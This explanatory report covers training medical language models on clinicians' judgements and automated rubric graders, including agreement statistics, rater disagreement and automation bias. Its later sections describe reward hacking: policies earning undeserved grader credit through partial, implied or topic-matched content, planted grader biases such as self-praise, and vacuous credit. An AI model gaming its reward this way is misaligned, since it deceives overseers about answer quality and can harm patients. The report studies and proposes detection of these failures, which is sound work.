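Clinicians judge a sample of answers, and a reward model trained on their judgements can score all 153,600. Comparing 2,000 pairs at six minutes a pair takes 200 hours, less than 3% of the time clinicians would need to judge every answer. The reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like those in the sample, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that the sample didn't contain and the reward model overrates. Clinicians therefore need to judge new answers as training continues.

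Even 200 hours can be hard to find. Au Yeung, Shek and colleagues (2024), in *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers*, describe a language-processing service in the UK's National Health Service for which clinicians had made 26,086 annotations of medical records. The paper calls annotation repetitive and often tedious, and reports that projects went best when clinicians had chosen a problem they wanted solved. The team planned to train a reward model on clinicians' rankings and rewritten answers but had not yet done so.

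The largest reported number of clinician evaluations comes from Hippocratic AI, describing its own product, agents that phone patients for education, follow-up and administration. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025), the company's co-founder and chief medical officer, claims that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated 307,038 calls, or about 49 each. He reports that correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.38% over four versions, while concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to zero.

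Bhimani credits a "continuous feedback loop" between finding errors and improving the system, but does not say that the clinicians' judgements were used as a reward or as training examples. Engineers could instead have used them to rewrite prompts, add safety checks or choose a different model. If the figures are right, they are evidence that clinicians tested the system extensively, but not that training on clinicians' feedback works.

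### From doctors' comments to a checklist

Developers can also turn a sample of clinicians' reactions into written criteria. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Feedback to Checklists*, using about 22,000 visits for which users of an AI scribe had left a written comment and a one-to-five-star rating. They built their checklist for the assessment and plan, which about 7,700 of the comments addressed.

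GPT-4o processed the comments in eight batches and generated 97 yes-or-no questions. Merging duplicates and removing questions that didn't apply to every visit left 50. To test whether a grader could apply each question, the team took ten notes that passed it, had a model rewrite them to fail, and kept the question if the grader caught at least 70% of the failures. This removed ten more, including one about avoiding speculative language. A search then selected 25 of the remaining 40 questions that covered many comments with little overlap.

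GPT-4o also wrote a generic ten-question checklist without seeing any comments. It covered 97.8% of the comments, nearly as many as the new checklist's 98.8%. The researchers also tried to predict whether each comment came with a one-star or five-star rating, based on which checklist questions it touched on. Their predictions were right 70% of the time with the new checklist and 62% with the generic one. But 62% of these ratings had one star, so always guessing one star would have done as well as using the generic checklist. In 109 pairs of notes that the company's clinical experts had compared, the preferred notes scored significantly higher on the new checklist, but the difference on the generic one was not significant.

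Zhou and colleagues used the checklist to evaluate notes offline and did not train a model on it. Its 25 yes-or-no questions could serve as a reward, with one point each, but the checklist would need revision first. Two questions cover the accuracy of medication details and two cover repetition, so a policy could score twice for the same quality. Using bullet points where appropriate also counts as much as stating the right diagnosis.

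The comments also limit what the checklist can contain. Zhou and colleagues point out that if nobody complains about wrong pronouns, the checklist may have no question about them. The same applies to dangerous omissions that busy doctors miss, even though they reliably notice clumsy paragraphs.

### What it means when a clinician accepts a draft

A scribe company has far more accepted drafts than comments, but a clinician's signature shows only that they let the draft through. They may have checked every line or skimmed it between patients, so counting each acceptance as approval would be convenient but unreliable.

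In the LLaMA-Clinic study, reviewers judged how ready each note was for use, assuming they would proofread and edit it themselves. They rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes higher than the physicians' notes on readiness overall, but slightly lower on accuracy. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that doctors may tolerate small factual errors when a note needs less editing. If so, a model rewarded when doctors accept its notes would learn to write notes that are easy to sign, and a fluent note with a wrong dose can be easier to sign than a correct note that is badly written.

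Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, makes acceptance an even weaker signal. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians worked through written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The researchers made this advice wrong on purpose, and ordinary drafts may be less misleading, but a system that counted agreement as approval would have treated about half of the harmful suggestions as good examples to learn from.

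Doctors may also have a legal reason to agree with AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments in which mock jurors considered cases where a radiologist had missed a problem on a scan. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when AI had flagged a missed brain bleed and 78.7% of the time when it had flagged a missed lung cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had missed the problem too. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor after learning the AI's error rate, a result that Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, also report in their summary of the research. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a related experiment in which jurors favoured the patient less often if the radiologist had read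 the scan twice.

These experiments measured jurors' opinions of cases in which the AI read a scan correctly and the doctor didn't. They didn't test how doctors behave or involve drafted text. Still, a doctor who knows the results has a reason to leave an AI's warning in the note even when they think it's mistaken. The lead researcher told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which clinicians order extra scans to protect themselves. A model trained on those clinicians' accepted drafts and edits would learn to recommend the extra scans.

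It is safer to treat a draft accepted without edits as unlabelled than as correct. An edit is better evidence because someone took the trouble to make it, but it provides little information about the surrounding sentences. To measure how often accepted drafts are accurate, an organisation could give a second clinician enough time to check a random sample of them carefully against the transcripts.

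### Why clinicians disagree

Even careful reviewers with enough time sometimes disagree. In a recent study, fifteen clinicians rated 250 items, mostly AI outputs, using OMNI, a tool that covers ten qualities, each on a four-point scale. They produced 9,600 ratings. Across four kinds of task, two raters gave exactly the same response between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the scale into "agree" and "disagree", keeping "not applicable" separate, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%.

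Much of the disagreement was therefore about the strength of the rating, which matters less for training, and a reward that uses only the direction would avoid it. But raters still differed on the direction, or on whether the question applied at all, in a fifth to two-fifths of the pairs. The instructions may be part of the reason. Each clinician had to imagine an expert's answer before rating, and clinicians who imagine different answers will rate the same text differently. Eight of the fifteen said they were only "somewhat confident" in imagining one.

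LLaMA-Clinic's reviewers agreed with each other more closely than OMNI's, scoring 0.80 to 0.83 against 0.49 to 0.80 on a statistic that gives partial credit for near misses. LLaMA-Clinic's reviewers were all generalists reading one kind of note, and the team had settled on a standard format in advance, but the studies differ in too many ways to say that this explains the closer agreement.

Raters can disagree for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason, which can't be identified from a low agreement figure alone. One rater may have misread a dose. Two may be using different definitions. Au Yeung and colleagues give the example of a record that mentions lung cancer and later just "the cancer", where one annotator could label the later mention as lung cancer and another as malignancy. Specialties also want different things, as in the split between spine and obesity physicians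 described later. The internists who set LLaMA-Clinic's note format warn that it might not suit orthopaedic surgeons. Resources matter too, since a rural clinic without a scanner may sensibly observe a patient whom a city hospital would scan at once. Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question, so good clinicians choose differently. HealthBench's physicians may have disagreed for any of these reasons.

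A short written reason with each rating helps separate errors from differences in clinical judgment. OMNI's raters left 4,010 comments, and a comment such as "wrong dose" calls for a different response from "I would have scanned".

### From several opinions to one reward

Majority vote works well for correcting occasional mistakes. If three clinicians each err independently one time in ten, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Jeong and colleagues used majority vote to check whether a practitioner might reasonably make their simulated edits. Three nurse practitioners judged each of 25 edits. The majority rated all 25 reasonable, but the vote was unanimous on only 22, and recording only the majority loses the three dissents. Majority vote also fails when the outvoted clinician is the only specialist, or the only one who noticed the danger.

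Adjudication gives a disputed case to someone with more expertise or more time. According to Bhimani, nurses at Hippocratic AI reviewed flagged calls and physicians settled the harder ones. Adjudication suits disputes about facts and safety, where somebody can look up the answer, but in matters of taste it makes one senior person's habits the standard.

Au Yeung and colleagues use a related method to find mistakes in their annotations. They train a model, check every case where it disagrees with the clinicians, and correct the clinician's label if it was wrong. This is efficient, but it can't find mistakes the model has learned from the clinicians, because the model and the clinicians agree in those cases.

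Clinicians at a rural clinic and a city hospital may disagree and both be right, so neither voting nor adjudication should settle the difference. Each setting needs its own rubric, and the prompt has to state the setting. Otherwise the same answer to the same question gets opposite rewards on different days, and the policy learns a compromise that may suit neither place.

The last option is to keep the spread of opinion. Suppose ten clinicians compare answers A and B. A reward model can learn from the share that chose A instead of from the winner's name:

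| Votes for A and B | Majority label | Lead for A that fits the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | none | 0 |
| 6–4 | A | 0.41 |
| 9–1 | A | 2.20 |
| 10–0 | A | no upper limit |

Majority labels are identical for the last three rows, so training keeps raising A's score in all of them. With vote shares as labels, training on a 6–4 vote stops raising A's score once its lead reaches 0.41. The policy then gains little from favoring one answer to a contested question and much more from getting the uncontested ones right.

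A 5–5 vote between two responses averages to zero whether all ten clinicians were indifferent or two groups of five each thought the other's choice was bad. Averaging is also the wrong way to treat a warning. If one clinician in ten says that a response contains a dangerous dose, someone should check the dose before averaging the votes.

When the evidence is unsettled, the best answer may be to tell the patient that doctors differ and explain what the choice depends on. If neither A nor B does this, the policy can't learn it from clinicians' votes between them, however the votes are counted. A clinician has to add it to one of the answers or to the rubric.

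## Whether an automated grader applies the criteria as clinicians would

The policy is trained to produce answers that the grader scores highly, so the grader has to apply each criterion as the clinicians who wrote it intended. The usual safeguard is to have clinicians and the grader judge the same answers before training and compare their verdicts. How strong the agreement appears depends on the statistic used, and a grader that passes this check may still misjudge answers once a policy is being trained against it.

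### One grader, several scores

Suppose clinicians read 1,000 answers to questions like the one about the feverish baby and find that 20 contain a dangerous omission, such as no advice to seek urgent care. An automated grader reads the same answers and flags 16 of those 20, along with 49 that the clinicians considered sound.

| | Dangerous omission | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the answer | 16 | 49 | 65 |
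| Grader passes the answer | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and the clinicians reach the same verdict, here (16 + 931) / 1,000, or 94.7%. But a grader that passed every answer would agree with the clinicians more often, because they passed 98% of the answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

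kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the clinicians would agree if each flagged answers at random, at their usual rates. The grader flags 6.5% of answers and the clinicians flag 2%, so by chance they would both flag 0.13% and both pass 91.63%, for a total of 91.76%. Kappa is then (0.947 − 0.9176) / (1 − 0.9176), or about 0.36. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the grader that passes everything.

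Two error rates are more useful for safety. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous omissions that the grader misses. It is 4 out of 20, or 20%, which can't be seen from the 94.7%. The false positive rate is the share of sound answers that the grader flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Because sound answers are so much more common than dangerous omissions, even a 5% false positive rate makes three-quarters of the flags wrong.

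Kappa also depends on the proportion of answers with dangerous omissions. If half of the 1,000 answers had them and the error rates stayed the same, agreement would fall to 87.5% but kappa would rise to 0.75. Kappa on one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to kappa on another. The false negative rate is more likely to stay similar across sets, but 20 dangerous answers are too few to measure it well. With 4 misses out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 42%. An organisation that wants a more precise estimate has to collect or write more dangerous answers for the test.

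HealthBench and *ClinConsensus* use macro F1. A verdict's F1 score is high only if the grader finds most of the cases where that verdict is correct and is usually right when it gives that verdict. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two verdicts' F1 scores, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. In the example, F1 is 0.38 for flags and 0.97 for passes, and macro F1 is 0.67.

### What it means to match physicians

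HealthBench's developers compared their grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on the 34 consensus criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, the grader had a macro F1 of 0.709. It agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, 55% to 75% of the time in both comparisons. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which implies 77.5% agreement, so the range and the 77.5% figure probably measure agreement in different ways. Physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

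On these criteria, replacing a physician with GPT-4.1 changes the verdict about as often as replacing one physician with another. This doesn't show that either GPT-4.1 or the physicians are right. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referral, so a grader could match their level of agreement and still miss many emergencies. The comparison also leaves out the case-specific criteria.

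A single automated grader applies any odd reading of a criterion to every answer in the training run, and the model being trained can learn it, whereas one person's odd reading among 186 physicians affects few verdicts. In the same analysis, differences in individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest came from the particular case. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

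*ClinConsensus* treats agreement between physicians as the realistic standard for a grader. The researchers measured it by comparing 90 physicians, mostly residents, with another 45, mostly more senior, on the same 82,500 verdicts. Agreement was substantial but uneven.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine language models judge answers to 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a physician agreed with the others (a kappa of 0.694 compared with 0.709). But physicians could decline to judge an answer outside their expertise, and they did so more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine models declined in no more than 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never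 did. If a grader never declines, its guesses are also used as rewards during training.

Four of the five models that had written answers also gave their own answers higher ratings than graders from other model families did. GRPO cancels a bonus given equally to every answer in a group, whether the grader is a model or a clinician. But if the grader scores certain phrases or layouts higher, training shifts the policy towards them. Philipp and colleagues say that their results do not establish clinical safety.

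### Repeating the same mistake

Organisations often check whether a grader gives the same verdict twice. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on 122 summaries that medical students wrote about simulated patients. Two experts had already agreed on scores for six qualities, including factual accuracy and how far the summary narrowed down the diagnosis. Four language models then scored every summary five times with each of four prompts.

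With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave practically identical scores across the five runs, but they matched the experts' scores only 59% of the time. Its Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two sets of ratings, was 1.00. Mistral Large was much less repeatable with that prompt, with a kappa of 0.66, but matched the experts 76% of the time. Including examples with the experts' reasoning raised Claude's match rate to 71%.

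These were 2024 and 2025 models marking students' work, so the percentages may not apply to current graders in patient care. But the difference between repeatability and accuracy matters for any grader used in training. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of answers, whereas if a grader makes the same mistake every time, the policy can learn to produce the answers it wrongly rewards.

Stadler and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1 to kappa for their yes-or-no qualities, because kappa can look misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are the same. That is reasonable for students' summaries, most of which were factually correct, but AC1 would be a poor choice for checking whether a grader catches rare dangers. In the example of 1,000 answers, AC1 is higher for the grader that passes everything (0.98) than for the one that misses one dangerous omission in five (0.94).

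Graders also find some criteria harder than others. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, review language-model graders in healthcare and conclude that they agree best with clinicians on concrete, observable qualities. Their clearest evidence is a study by Diekmann and colleagues, in which three experts rated each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions and five open models rated the same answers. On average, the models matched the experts' majority or middle rating this often:

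| Quality | Match with experts |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 99.0% |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 95.4% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Extent of harm | 70.0% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |
| Empathy | 48.6% |

The graders were much better at judging what an answer contained than at noticing what it left out. One model matched the experts on missing content only 13% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But omission is the failure that matters most in the fever example, where the answer without urgent advice contains nothing false. Genovese and colleagues also warn that a grader with high overall agreement can still miss rare failures, and they recommend deliberately testing severe and unusual cases.

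The review also covers methods that narrow the gap. VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues, splits a hospital summary into separate statements and checks each one against the patient's record. It agreed with clinicians' settled verdicts on 92.7% of sentences. The task suits an automated grader because the grader has both the statement and the record that contains the evidence.

### What training does to a grader's mistakes

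None of these comparisons tested a grader on answers from a model trained with that grader's scores as its reward. GRPO reinforces answers that receive undeserved credit as well as those that deserve it, so a grader's error rate can rise during training even though the grader hasn't changed.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on about 12,500 medical questions, changing only the grader. The weaker grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in training. The stronger was GPT-OSS-120B, the grader in the heart study. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the answers, but its verdicts were not part of the reward.

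| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Verdicts that wrongly refused credit | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Macro F1 against medical experts, on other answers | 0.763 | 0.802 |
| New points that the panel rejected during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at start, peak and step 450 | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

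Mahmoud and colleagues call the second and third rows false positive and false negative rates. They treat credit as the positive verdict, so they count a missed omission as a false positive, whereas the example of 1,000 answers counts it as a false negative. The two rows and agreement add up to 100%, so the rows appear to be shares of all verdicts, which makes the weaker grader look better than it was. The panel judged that answers earned only about 29% of the rubric points before training. If a similar share of criteria was met, GPT-4o-mini gave credit on about 32.5% of criteria, and nearly a third of that credit was wrong. By the same calculation, about 16% of the credit GPT-OSS-120B gave was wrong.

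To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on 300 held-out questions every 25 steps and looked only at points it had just gained:

exploitation rate = newly credited points that all three panel models reject / all newly credited points

Suppose the grader credited the policy's answer to the parent with only the urgent assessment at the last test, and now also credits dosing, fluids and warning signs, worth 4, 3 and 5 points. The exploitation rate for this answer is 5/12, or 42%, if all three panel models reject the credit for warning signs, and zero if only two do. The actual rate pools the points from all 300 questions.

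With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, the share of newly awarded credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The training reward kept rising while both scores fell. The policy still scored higher on both measures than before training.

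With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Using a larger policy didn't help when training used the weaker grader. The rate for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

An organisation could easily have approved the weaker grader after comparing it with human experts. Its macro F1 of 0.763 was only four points below the stronger grader's and higher than the 0.709 for HealthBench's own grader, though the HealthBench score was measured on different answers.

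### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited points, from the medical runs and two similar ones in science. They sorted the explanations into three types of about equal size. These invented examples use more detailed versions of the fever criteria:

| Type of failure | Share | What the criterion requires | What wrongly earns credit |
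|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The dose by weight and how often to repeat it | The dose alone |
| Treating something implied as if the answer said it | 34.6% | Telling the parent to get urgent assessment for a young infant | "Young babies can become ill quickly" |
| Matching the topic and not the exact claim | 29.4% | How often to offer feeds, and the signs of dehydration | "Keep your baby well hydrated" |

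All three kinds of answer are easier to write than the one the clinician wanted. "Keep your baby well hydrated" fits almost any answer about fever, so if the grader gives credit for it, the reward does not push the policy to learn the signs of dehydration. The second failure is the most dangerous here, because a parent may not draw the conclusion that the grader drew.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. The largest group within the three types, about a third of all cases, involved criteria that required two things and answers that supplied only one. The graders had instructions to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion. Splitting such criteria in two would probably work better than repeating the instruction, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that. They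 also found that some rubrics leave things out, a separate problem that a better grader would not fix.

### How far to trust the panel

The reference panel consists of language models, which may share mistakes with the graders. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel and the graders with medical experts, the panel's members had macro F1 scores between 0.797 and 0.809, and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, scored 0.802. By that measure, it is as good as the models checking it, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's errors. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain by panel errors, especially since HealthBench scores, which use physicians' criteria, also fell.

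The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so the exact figures could change in a second run. *MetaRubric* provides some independent support from a different model trained on HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. In both, the training reward rose while the scores given by three stronger models fell.

Clinicians could replace the panel for a small sample. By reviewing 100 newly credited points at each test, they would measure the rate to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish 39% from 65%. They would have to repeat the review throughout training, because a single check at the start would measure only the 39% rate.

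### A warning sign from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a signal that needs no grader. This signal, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy writes with the rubric and without it.

They first show the policy a question together with its rubric and sample ten answers. The policy then calculates how probable each of those answers is with the rubric in view, and again with only the question:

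gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers while it had the rubric. A gap of −0.3 would mean that a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to cover the right content without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy is instead learning phrases that the grader wrongly rewards, the gap stops closing.

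The gap correlated strongly with the panel's score in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). In the medical run with the weaker grader, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250, but judging by the training reward, the best place to stop was the end of the run. Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because answers lengthened most under the weaker grader, where the gap stalled.

The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. It did so here, where the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the criteria in view, about twice the best score that training achieved without them. A policy that lacks the medical knowledge to follow its rubric would provide a worse standard. The gap also doesn't show which criterion the grader is misreading, or whether the rubric itself is wrong. It is a reason to stop and look at the answers, but clinicians would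 still have to find the fault.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all the grader's biases or when the policy begins to exploit one, so it's hard to tell whether a warning sign works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by planting a bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary grader's score:

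training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

The feature that earns the bonus is a set of particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format. The researchers record the ordinary score separately, so they can see when the policy starts earning the bonus without giving better answers.

On HealthBench questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit three of the four biases, but not the one towards a fixed format. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 460. It began sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training on good answers then made that feature more common too. This pattern is based on six runs, but if it holds, a clinical organisation should worry most about biases towards features common in good answers, such as a kind closing sentence.

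| Training on HealthBench | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 |
| Bias towards particular words | 44.4 |
| Bias towards blessings | 43.2 |
| Bias towards self-praise | 36.1 |

The self-praise bias left the policy worse than before training. The other two biases removed most of the benefit of training, but a policy that exploited either one would still have beaten the untrained model, so a before-and-after comparison would not have revealed the problem.

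Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and tries to identify when exploitation began. Because they planted the biases, they know when it began and can check the agent's answer. A clinical organisation could test its own monitoring in the same way, by adding a bonus for "I hope your little one feels better soon" to a trial run and seeing how long its reviewers take to notice. Quick detection would be encouraging but not conclusive, because real biases are usually smaller than a half-point bonus and mixed together. CHERRL's ordinary score also comes from a language model with its own biases.

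### Credit for something that isn't there

*MetaRubric* focuses on vacuous credit, which is credit given for content missing from the answer. Such credit put the wrong answer first in the fever example. In another case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still gives it credit.

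To find out how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When the researchers deleted generic sentences instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, so removing the required content made surprisingly little difference. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of that content in some answers, which would make the graders look worse than they are. An organisation can guard against this by having a clinician make the deletions. For the most important criteria, such as urgent assessment, a few dozen edited answers would be enough to reveal a grader this unreliable.

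*MetaRubric* changes the reward so that empty answers earn less. The grader gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The reward uses only the lowest score. If the grader gives "Young babies can become ill quickly" 0.8 for satisfying the urgent-assessment criterion but 0.1 for containing the advice, the criterion earns 0.1 of its points, compared with 0.45 if the two scores were averaged.

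Because all three scores come from the same grader, it may overlook the missing advice each time. A second, more independent check uses a small model that reads only the policy's reply and tries to answer multiple-choice questions about facts that should be in it. The researchers discard any question the small model can answer without seeing the reply, so general medical knowledge isn't enough. The policy loses reward if, for example, the small model can't work out from the reply when a young infant needs urgent assessment.

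Two further changes reduce the reward for vague answers. Each training question is paired with a copy in which one important fact, such as the patient's age, is different, so an answer that ignores that fact can't fully satisfy both rubrics. The system also rewrites loose criteria between stages of training. For the stent patient, "considers the patient's location" would become "asks for the patient's location". The system keeps a revision only if grading with the new wording matches reference verdicts on held-out cases more closely and the criterion still requires the same thing.

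Together, these changes raised scores on HealthBench-Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Gains on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, were larger, at 6 to 20 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed grader.

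## Why a higher rubric score can mean a worse answer, and what stricter scoring changes

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give the worse answer the higher score. In the fever example, an answer that never mentions urgent assessment scored higher than one that gives only that advice. Researchers have proposed two explanations. Rubrics may leave out qualities that matter, such as whether the answer is true or short enough for a worried parent to use. Alternatively, adding up points may let several minor merits make up for a serious omission. Clinicians would need to write more criteria to fix the first problem, but they could fix the second by changing the formula and keeping the criteria they have.

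### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked whether a better grader is enough. They took the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two graders, and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. The three models of their reference panel judged the answers with the rubric and again without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. In the second round they also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

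| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, and they improved only in completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a clinician can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead, ramble or get something subtly wrong. They used a language model to sort 12,956 of the criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether a statement is true or something is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria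 it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the policy met more of the presence criteria on a question, it made more claims and more of them were wrong, although the proportion of wrong claims was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. The number of wrong claims matters to a patient as well as the proportion, because a single wrong dose can cause harm.

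This evidence is correlational. All the medical runs used rubrics weighted equally heavily towards presence criteria, and nobody trained a second policy on a rubric with more prohibitions for comparison. Something else about training could have produced both the longer answers and the lower ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and name that experiment as a next step. They found a weaker reversal on HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. That fits their explanation, but they tested the same trained policy there, so the result doesn't show what training on HealthBench's mix would do.

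The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either. The instructions called for separate ratings of conciseness and relevance, and for scoring a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Most clinicians would agree with that ranking, but the instructions closely match the trained model's weaknesses, so they may account for part of the 78.4%.

### When small merits pay for a large omission

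*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the same reversal to additive scoring, which gives each criterion a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as much as a correct decision about urgent care. The model can already write the reminder but may lack the clinical reasoning needed for the decision, so adding reminders is an easier way to raise the reward during training.

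The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with 20 to 30 criteria each, then tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria not used in training. *Coverage* is the score on the case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria for whether the answer handles the situation properly for the particular person. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the runs, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

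One test question is "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, and the grader marked both of the physicians' criteria as unmet. Neither criterion depends on how many topics the answer covers. The first requires a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist, and easy for the parent to find in the text. The second requires the model to find out what it needs to know about the baby or give advice for each likely situation.

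The researchers could see the incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the additive reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they paraphrased an answer.

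### Changing the formula and keeping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether adding up points was responsible by keeping the criteria and changing how they become a reward. In its method, ProRubric, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency or planning tests. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The program then adds up the groups' points.

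The comparisons below include ProRubric and several controls. Each figure for a trained model is an average of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Added up, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Added up, with critical criteria worth more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
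| Same wording, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same wording, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Added up, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and new weights recovered almost none. The grouping result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the scoring formula and kept the wording of the criteria the same.

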